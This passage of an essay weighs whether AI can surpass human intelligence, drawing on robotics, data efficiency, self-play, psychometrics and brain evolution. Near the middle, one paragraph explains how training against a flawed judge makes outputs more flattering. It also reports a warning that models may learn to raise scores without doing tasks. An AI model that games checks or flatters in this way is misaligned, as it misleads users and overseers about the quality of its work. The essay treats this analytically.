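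Lacking bodily feelings might affect performance as well as experience. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions. One spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings normally mark some options as bad before people start to reason, so they don't have to consider every option. A machine without such feelings might have the same trouble in a new situation, when nobody has told it what matters.

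Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment, and that an equally demanding goal could take its place. They also point out that although every intelligent agent so far has been an organism, intelligence may not depend on being alive. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, includes symbol grounding among 23 separate requirements for general intelligence, but acknowledges that humans are the only example available for study. With a single example, it is hard to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have, so Ma and Narayanan's point about the evidence is fair.

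The reply works well for tasks with a clear standard of success, but less well for a request like "look after my mother", where much of the job is noticing what matters. Companies address this by training models on people's judgements of good and bad answers, so the models' standards come from people, who do have bodies. Those standards may fail in situations that nobody judged. But Damasio's patients had bodies and still decided badly, which suggests that good decisions depend on a working signal of good and bad. A living body is one source of that signal, but nobody has shown that it is the only one.

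Pothos and Widdows make the bolder claim that embodiment is among the essential ingredients of the highest human accomplishments, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. The scientific part of this claim is easy to test, because one important theory from a machine without a body would refute it.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to do things people find hard, such as playing chess, but very hard to get them to do things people find easy, such as picking things up. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless even though they are extremely complicated. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and may feel hard only because we are not very good at it.

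The paradox also applies within physical work. At a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, humanoid robots sprinted at superhuman speed while others competed at making beds and serving drinks, according to The Business Times' *My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix*. A running track is the same at every step, but Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* explains that a towel stretches, wrinkles and flops over itself, so a robot has to work out what state the towel is in before every movement.

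Robots have nevertheless become good at folding laundry. Popular Science reports that a machine built by the French company Gobano Robotics folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a success rate of 99.5%. It worked at 68% of a human worker's speed, so in 18 hours it did about 12 hours of human work, which is more than most people do in a day. Sunday, another robotics company, announced a model in 2026 that folded laundry successfully 99.1% of the time in places it had never been.

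Whole chores are harder. In September 2026 the California company Figure tested its humanoid robot in 30 homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that beds vary in height and objects turn up half hidden in unexpected places. The robot finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. If failures are independent, a robot with that success rate would complete five chores in a row about 5.5% of the time, compared with about 96% for a robot with a 99.1% success rate.

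An otherwise similar model that skipped the initial training on recordings of human behaviour managed only 9%. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes how the company collects these recordings through an app, to which more than 44,000 people a week contribute videos of what they do. The robot therefore learns a great deal from what other bodies have done, a little like the passive kitten, and then practises specific tasks, as the active kitten did. This counts against the strict claim that each learner needs its own bodily experience, but supports the weaker claim that the data must include somebody's bodily experience.

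Robots do better where people can arrange the surroundings. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. In homes, people still help the robots. Market Business News reports that owners of NEO, a $20,000 robot from 1X, can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that a San Francisco company now offers house cleaning by humanoid robots. But Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* against judging the field by its videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. He also notes that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try, and that almost all the visible progress in AI has been in work done inside a computer.

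### Where a body matters

The embodiment objection is strongest for skilled manual work in unprepared settings, such as plumbing in an old house, nursing and most housework. Machines were well behind people at such work in late 2026, and the kitten experiment suggests that they will need practice in the world to catch up. But robots have bodies and can practise. The objection would rule out superhuman performance in these domains only if a *living* body were necessary, and the experiments on kittens and blind people did not test that.

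The objection is weak in domains where both the task and the feedback can be digital, including mathematics, programming and board games. Exceeding humans in these domains would be enough for AI to count as superhuman, but not as AGI under any definition that includes physical skill.

Many jobs fall in between. An architect works on a screen but has to know how a staircase feels to someone with bad knees, and models can learn some of that from what people write. Chemistry requires physical work in the laboratory, but a machine could design the experiments and leave people or simple robots to carry them out. It might then surpass every human chemist at choosing experiments and still have to wait for them to finish.

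## Evidence on learning and the supply of data

Figure's robots learn housework partly from videos that thousands of people send in, whereas a child can learn to make a bed from one parent. Comparisons like this lead to three objections: that machines learn far less efficiently than children, that human text will run out, and that a system trained on what people produce can't do better than they did. Each could be true without the others. The first two bear on premise 3, because they would make it harder to build a machine that matches people. The third would count against premise 4, however much text there was.

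### A child's words and a model's tokens

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear at most about a million words a month, and that those who grow up with little talk around them hear about a tenth as many. By the age of 12, that comes to between about 14 million and 144 million words. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses 100 million as the total for an English-speaking child of about that age.

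Developers count training text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla. In words, that is about 3,750 and 7,500 times what the 12-year-old has heard. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model Centaur was built on, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is over 100,000 times what the 12-year-old has heard. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

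These ratios depend on what counts as the start of learning. One of Frank's explanations for the gap is that evolution shaped children's brains before they heard a word. A language model starts from random numbers, so its training must also supply some of what children inherit. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, too little to pass on a library's worth of knowledge, but evolution could have given children a very good way of learning.

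It may therefore be fairer to compare a person with a model that has finished its main training. Such a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, though Frank says this ability appears only after training on very large amounts of text. People still have one advantage in this comparison, because a model usually loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless someone trains it further.

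### Children who see and children who don't

Children also see, touch and act, so words are only part of their data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which gives about 10¹⁴ bytes. Llama's fifteen trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this count the child has received more data. But the count overstates the child's useful data, because a child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns very little.

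Language learning in blind children is a problem for this explanation. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 children blind from birth with those of thousands of sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with a lot of variation, but knew much the same kinds of words. Some blind children also learn words for seeing. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who raised her hands when someone told her to "look up", whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back.

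So sight probably speeds up language learning, but lacking it delays a child by months rather than thousands of years. Blind children still touch things and talk with people who respond to them. Frank suggests that this interaction is another reason children need so few words, since adults simplify what they say and usually talk about whatever the child is doing. None of this evidence separates the benefit of interaction from that of a good inherited way of learning.

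In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested how much a machine could learn from one child's experience. A boy wore a camera on his head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained a neural network on 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking hours, to match what he saw with what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the video, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the training data so that words no longer went with the right scenes, it did little better than guessing.

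The network had no built-in knowledge of words or objects, so at least some word learning doesn't require such knowledge. But the test covered only 22 words, all for things the boy often saw. Accuracy fell to 35% on cut-out pictures of objects from outside the video. The network also learned passively, like the kitten in the basket. And a two-year-old can do far more with words than point at the right picture.

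### Language models on a child's budget

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on either 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper training methods and models similar enough to people that researchers can learn something about children from experiments on the models. One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

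The results are better than the ratios above suggest. According to the organisers' report, the first year's winner outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The best entry in 2024 learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. In 2025 the organisers ranked entries separately on language tasks and on resemblance to people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner on language tasks with 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026, for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

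The budget resembles a child's less than it seems to. The rules let a model go through its text ten times, so it can process a billion words, and they don't limit how much computation it uses. The models also don't seem to learn as children do. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, didn't make the mistakes children make even when it was given some of a child's limits.

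BabyLM therefore weakens the claim that machines need trillions of words to learn grammar. It does much less to explain how a child with the same input can learn a new board game at school, Frank's example of what people do with little data.

Inefficient learning mostly increases the data and computation AI needs to exceed humans, rather than preventing it from doing so. A machine that needs 10,000 times as much text as a person can still overtake that person if the text exists and the machine reads it in a few weeks. Inefficiency is a handicap where data is scarce. If doctors have recorded only 200 cases of a disease, a machine that needs two million will not have enough to learn from.

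### The forecast that text would run out

An inefficient learner could also run out of data. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens and that developers would be training models on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

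For a while, the worry about data seemed justified. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a large conference that pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text) was coming to an end as people knew it because the internet's text had run out (Lee, *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*). Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted that most reports blamed disappointing results on a shortage of good data, but that good data might have been giving smaller returns. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* blamed a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models.

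In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models predict internal code that was kept out of their training. The measure, log-perplexity, uses the same formula as Centaur's score but applies it to the next token, and lower is again better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. At those scores, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

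Most of that improvement came recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the research group METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

It is somewhat unclear what the bend in the line means. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A commenter called gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the line mainly reflects catching up and may not last. OpenAI itself credits long-term research and investment in computing,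 with a smaller contribution from AI.

On either reading, pretraining didn't stall when the 2022 forecast implied it might. But this doesn't refute the estimate of the text supply, because companies don't publish how much text they use, and most of the period the 2024 forecast covers is still to come.

AI models may be getting more out of the same text. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent growth in ability came from better algorithms and not only from more computation. He added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each adjustable number in the model. With 10²⁶ operations, a model with a trillion such numbers could train on at most 17 trillion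 tokens, about 6% of the supply that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. A model a tenth of that size could train on more than half of the supply, so we can't infer from Anthropic's figure how much text is left.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes small-scale tests of methods and text collections published from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the data gains came from choosing and cleaning web pages more carefully, so these gains can't continue indefinitely with a fixed set of pages. The essay leaves open whether text written by AI can make up for this limit. It also says that careful selection may matter less for the largest models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

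### More ability from the same pretraining

Human text matters less if models can improve without it, and some already have. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the abilities of several OpenAI models on an index that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
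|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning is also the main way to overcome the limits of imitation.

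### How a learner can beat its teachers

Suppose 25 judges answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85,

adding up the cases from k = 13 to k = 25. C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 25. A student who copies a judge at random will be right 60% of the time, but one who learns what most judges say will be right 85% of the time, and so will beat every one of them. With 101 judges, the figure is 98%.

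Majority voting stops working when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right on two-thirds of the questions, but only a 20% chance on the rest because of a common misconception. Each judge is still right 60% of the time. But the majority of a large group is almost always right about the first kind of question and almost always wrong about the second, so it scores about 67%, and adding more judges won't help. For example, polling more astronomers in 1500 would not have corrected the belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe.

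In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in chess by training networks to predict the next move in games between weak human players. A network that copies these players exactly, choosing each move as often as they do, can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. But raising the network's move probabilities to a power and rescaling them makes it favour its most likely moves. For example, squaring probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rescaling them gives 66%, 24% and 11%. Higher powers push the first move towards 100%, which amounts to taking a vote among the players.

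With this setting, a network trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500. A player that strong should score about 95% against one rated 1,000. The network trained on players rated up to 1,300 also surpassed the players it learned from, but the one trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger players' games were less varied, so there were fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. Voting may therefore be less useful for surpassing the best people in a field, since they have often read the same books and may share the same blind spots.

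Predicting a text can also take more ability than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that text records results that its authors couldn't have predicted. Someone can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" after a single multiplication, but predicting the right-hand side from the left requires finding the factors, which becomes extremely hard for large numbers. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore be much more capable than the people who wrote it. This means that human ability doesn't limit the goal of training, but it doesn't show that training gets anywhere near that goal.

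### Self-play and checkable answers

A vote can only select an answer that some of the teachers gave. To find a better answer, a learner needs another test of which answers are good. In a game, the rules provide that test.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no human games. It began by playing randomly against itself. For each position, its network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then used the network to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network had suggested. After each game, training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had found and to predict the actual winner. The improved network made later searches better, and because the program played itself, its opponent was always equally strong.

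After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on the games of human experts. That network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught one but lost to it, so the network that played more like people was the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero did not learn efficiently, since a person playing one game a day would need over 13,000 years to play as many. But it could generate its own games, so it could not run out of them.

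Language models can learn from mathematics and programming in a similar way. In one common method, which doesn't require a human to write out solutions, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.125, so each right attempt is 0.875 above average and each wrong one is 0.125 below. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences.

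The model does have to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem once in ten tries, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is 81%. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, the chance is 1.6%, and it will learn almost nothing from that problem until training on easier ones has improved it. Pretraining on human text still matters because it gets the model to the point where some attempts succeed. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as a way to bring out abilities that pretraining has already created.

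Even if that is all it does, it can still let a model outperform people. If a model finds a correct proof only once in a thousand attempts, a checker can pick it out. Several models solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, and they couldn't have copied human solutions because none existed.

### Where there is no cheap check

Many jobs have no such checker. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that real work often involves other people and shifting goals, and that people may not agree afterwards on whether someone did it well. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification, and denies that gains in programming are evidence of broad superintelligence. The distinction between programming and broader ability is fair, since a method that depends on checking should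 work best where checking is easy.

Developers can instead use human judges, who don't have to be able to do the work themselves. Many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. But training against a judge also rewards the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge's scores depend equally on how good an essay is and how much it flatters the reader, and that the two vary independently. If a program writes 100 essays and keeps the one with the highest score, that essay will on average be 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one, and also 1.8 standard deviations more flattering. With a perfect judge, it would be 2.5 standard deviations better. Training on the flawed judge's scores can therefore improve a model's essays while also making them more flattering. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that faulty automated checks may also lead a model to learn to raise its score without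 doing the task.

In other fields a good check exists but takes years. A machine planning a school reform would have to wait as long as a person, perhaps a decade, to see how the pupils turn out. Practising in a simulation would be quicker, but what the machine learned would help only as far as the simulation resembled real schools.

Slow and unreliable feedback also holds people back. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked, while a school reformer may never find out. Human experts in fields with poor feedback are therefore probably much further from the best possible performance, and a machine wouldn't need to be very good to exceed them. But the same poor feedback would make it hard to train such a machine and to tell whether it had exceeded them.

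## What is unusual about human intelligence

If human experts fall far short of the best possible performance in fields with poor feedback, they may do so in other fields too, as premise 4 implies. Some critics reply that there is no general intelligence for machines to exceed, because minds differ in kind and cannot be ranked on any scale. Others credit human achievements to culture more than to brains, so they think comparing one machine with one person is a mistake.

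### Whether there is anything to exceed

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses near the top and machines climbing past them. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he points out that we have no measure for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also thinks minds involve trade-offs, so a machine that did everything would do each thing less well than a specialist.

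Comparing abilities doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Suppose Anna scores 8 out of 10 in chemistry and 5 in law, while Ben scores 5 and 8. Nobody can say which of them is better overall without deciding how much each subject counts. A machine that scores 9 in both is better than either of them, however much each subject counts. To be superhuman, an AI only has to outperform people in enough individual domains.

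The trade-off between breadth and skill applies to machines with the same resources. A broad machine could lose to a specialised one in every domain and still beat the best person in each. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions. He denies only that any single machine will do everything better, but the lack of a single scale of intelligence doesn't rule out such a machine.

The psychologist Steven Pinker compares "superintelligence" to "superpower" in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Superman can fly, see through walls and lift cars. Real machines can do all of these things, but each uses its own technology, and no single property called "superpower" explains them. Pinker thinks intelligence is a similar bundle of abilities, each of which needs its own engineering. Even driving, which has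 a simple goal and few controls, was still unsolved after years of heavy investment when he wrote.

Aaronson answers that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have raised the same objection to the computer, asking why one device should play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult sums. This is a good reply to the idea that it is inherently absurd for one system to have so many abilities. However, computers can do all those jobs because the jobs reduce to the same few operations on stored symbols. Experiments would have to show whether chemistry, law and comforting a child have enough in common for one system to learn them all.

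### The general factor in test scores

People's test scores seem to support the idea of a single scale. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, even ones that look unrelated. As Pothos and Widdows recount, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor, now called *g*, contributes to performance on every test, along with abilities specific to each. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities instead, such as verbal fluency and perceptual speed. Later psychologists, including John Carroll in 1993, combined the two views in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the bottom and general ones above them. Scores on these tests predict success in education and at work.

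The factor is a weighted total of the scores, chosen to capture as much of the difference between people as possible. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, it captures a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, this is 46%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be only 10%.

A general factor can come from many small causes rather than a single cause in the brain, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose people differ in 100 independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no single ability affects every test.

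*g* also describes how people differ, and people all have roughly the same kind of brain. In people, a good memory for digits goes with good reasoning, but Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, could recall 256 digits and still sorted cards worse than people do. Pinker jokes that if superintelligence means a very high IQ score, it has existed since the 1970s, when short programs could beat everyone at several parts of an IQ test. He accepts *g* as a measure of people but compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars, which doesn't explain how an engine works.

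Groups of similar machines can have a general factor of their own. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one in the test scores of several hundred language models. But that factor describes how the models differ from one another and doesn't put them on the same scale as people.

### Specialised people and specialised machines

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even people aren't generally intelligent. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. In their view, people evolved to learn the skills that kept their ancestors alive, and think their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots.

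Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that a human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but add that it would hardly matter if true, because real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Hassabis and Musk describe what is possible in principle and Goldfeder and colleagues describe what is possible in practice.

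Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which no learning method does best on every possible problem. The AI researcher François Chollet had used the same argument. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that one method can be more general than another even if none is completely general.

He illustrates this with predictions about a coin that may be biased. One program always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal if that happens to be the coin's bias and poor otherwise. Another program uses Laplace's rule. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

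(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

A program using Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a 50% chance, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 67%. It can learn any bias. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the program will settle on one third and never detect the pattern, which a person would soon notice. Laplace's rule therefore works in more situations than the fixed guess, and a person can handle more situations than either. Similarly, people could walk on the Moon because enough of what they had learned on Earth was still true there.

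Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with a new goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". They define it as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. So they accept premise 4 and set a more ambitious goal than superhuman AI requires. They predict that a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry won't match a specialist in either task, unless it contains specialised parts. A system with such parts could still exceed people in many domains by sending each task to the right part.

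### A large primate brain

Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. Calculators and chess programs outperform people at arithmetic and chess. For thinking more broadly, some of the best evidence comes from comparing brains.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's team counted neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei. Her paper *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) reports that people have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she explains that a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as large, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a 1.5-kilogram brain would have about 12 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion in a person. She estimates 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla.

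The popular figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it comes from the brains of four men, so the average for all men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women found between 62 and 72 billion. But even 62 billion is more than twice the estimate for a chimpanzee.

The total number of neurons can also mislead. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, although Herculano-Houzel had once predicted that people have more than any other animal. Of the elephant's neurons, 97.5% are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex, which is heavily involved in reasoning and planning, has only 5.6 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations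 make a human brain?*. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of about 16 billion for the human cortex. Humans may not have the most cortical neurons, however, since another team estimated in 2014 that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion.

If people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having about three times as many neurons of the same kind, it would be a strange coincidence for more neurons to stop helping at exactly the human number. This argument is only suggestive, because no primate has 200 billion neurons, and the whale shows that having more neurons doesn't guarantee anything we would recognise as greater intelligence.

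### Food, birth and signal speed

Human brains probably stopped growing for reasons unrelated to the limits of thought, such as the difficulty of getting enough food. Herculano-Houzel estimates that each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, in rodents and primates alike. The 60 billion neurons that people have gained since an orangutan-sized ancestor therefore need another 360 kilocalories a day, which great apes would struggle to find. Like Thagard, she thinks cooking solved this problem. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes this, partly because the earlier calculations left out the extra meat and fat that early humans probably ate. Engineers can supply energy to a machine much more easily. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 360 kilocalories of electricity costs about four cents, so a machine that used a thousand times as much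 energy for the same gain would cost about $42 a day to run.

Aaronson names the birth canal as another limit. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) found that human babies have the tightest fit of any living ape, but that the fit is even tighter in several smaller primates. These include squirrel monkeys, whose babies' heads are larger than the opening they pass through. Much of the human brain's growth also happens after birth. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* reports that a newborn human has at most 30% of its adult brain mass, compared with 40–65% in great apes. According to *Take it to the limit*, it is unclear whether the mother's pelvis or her metabolism sets the limit at birth. The birth canal may therefore be a weaker constraint than Aaronson suggests, but whatever limit it sets does not apply to machines.

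Signal speed would limit brains even if food were unlimited. As a brain grows, its neurons get further apart and need more wiring. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that long-distance wiring takes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. In a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, it would take up about half. Signals would also take longer to arrive, and *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* suggests that this delay may favour brains that keep related skills close together. Hofman calculates that processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain, and concludes that people are close to the limits of biological intelligence.

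Even on Hofman's figures, intelligence could somewhat exceed the human level. His limit also depends on nerve fibres, which carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second. Signals in a cable travel over a million times faster, so a computer could be much larger than a brain before delays limited its useful size.

These comparisons strongly suggest that physics allows better thinkers than people. They support the stronger reading of premise 4, that people can build such thinkers, less well, because an engineer may have more energy and faster wires than evolution had and still not know how to use them to build a better thinker.

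### Time, computation and communication

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what seems distinctive about human thinking comes from three limits: people have little time to learn, one brain each to think with, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. Machines face these limits to different degrees, or not at all, so Griffiths expects their intelligence to differ in kind.

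Because human lives are short, it is valuable to learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing that many. A short life also affects how long to keep exploring. A visitor with one evening left in a town should go back to the best restaurant so far, while someone who has just moved there should try new ones. Griffiths suggests that people explore most in childhood because they have the most time left to use what they learn. A machine that passes its experience on to its successors doesn't have this time limit, so it can usefully explore for much longer.

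Limited computation makes it sensible to take shortcuts. Griffiths describes the problem with a theory called rational metareasoning, in which one chooses the computation c that gives the largest value of

maxₐ E_c[u(a)] − cost(c).

The first term is the expected benefit of the action *a* that looks best after the computation, and the second measures the time and other resources the computation uses. Suppose a glance at a map saves a driver 5 minutes on average and takes 1 minute, while a careful comparison of routes saves 12 minutes and takes 10. The glance saves a net 4 minutes and the comparison only 2, so the driver should glance. A computer that can compare the routes in a second should do so. Some habits that psychologists describe as irrational may therefore make sense only for slow thinkers.

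People and computers solve the Rubik's cube differently. Computer calculations have shown that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little pattern and come from an enormous table. The fastest people use about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences and work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Griffiths argues that breaking a problem into subgoals isn't essential to intelligence, because a system with enough computing power can plan all the way to the end. This may be why Go experts find some of the moves made by programs alien.

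Limited communication explains why people need language and teaching, which would matter much less to minds that could copy one another's contents directly. Because no one lives long enough to learn everything, limited communication also explains why people need schools, companies and scientific journals.

Removing a limit isn't always an advantage. Pothos and Widdows mention Elissa Newport's argument that a small working memory can make complex things easier to learn. Machines also face some of the same limits as people in certain jobs. Griffiths's examples are cosmology, where data is scarce, and a space probe with little power and a slow radio link to Earth. Machines should have the smallest advantage over people in work like this.

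### What people owe to culture

Brains as large as ours are much older than science. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do, and our own species lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote anything down. Bigger brains therefore can't explain why people began building telescopes only recently. The usual explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it.

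In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the right tool to reach it. Others were social, such as watching someone solve a problem and copying the solution. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tests right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children scored 74% and the apes about half that. The children had an advantage because the testers were human, so the apes had to learn from another species. But the result fits the idea that people are born with a special talent for learning from others and get much of their skill with physical problems later, through culture.

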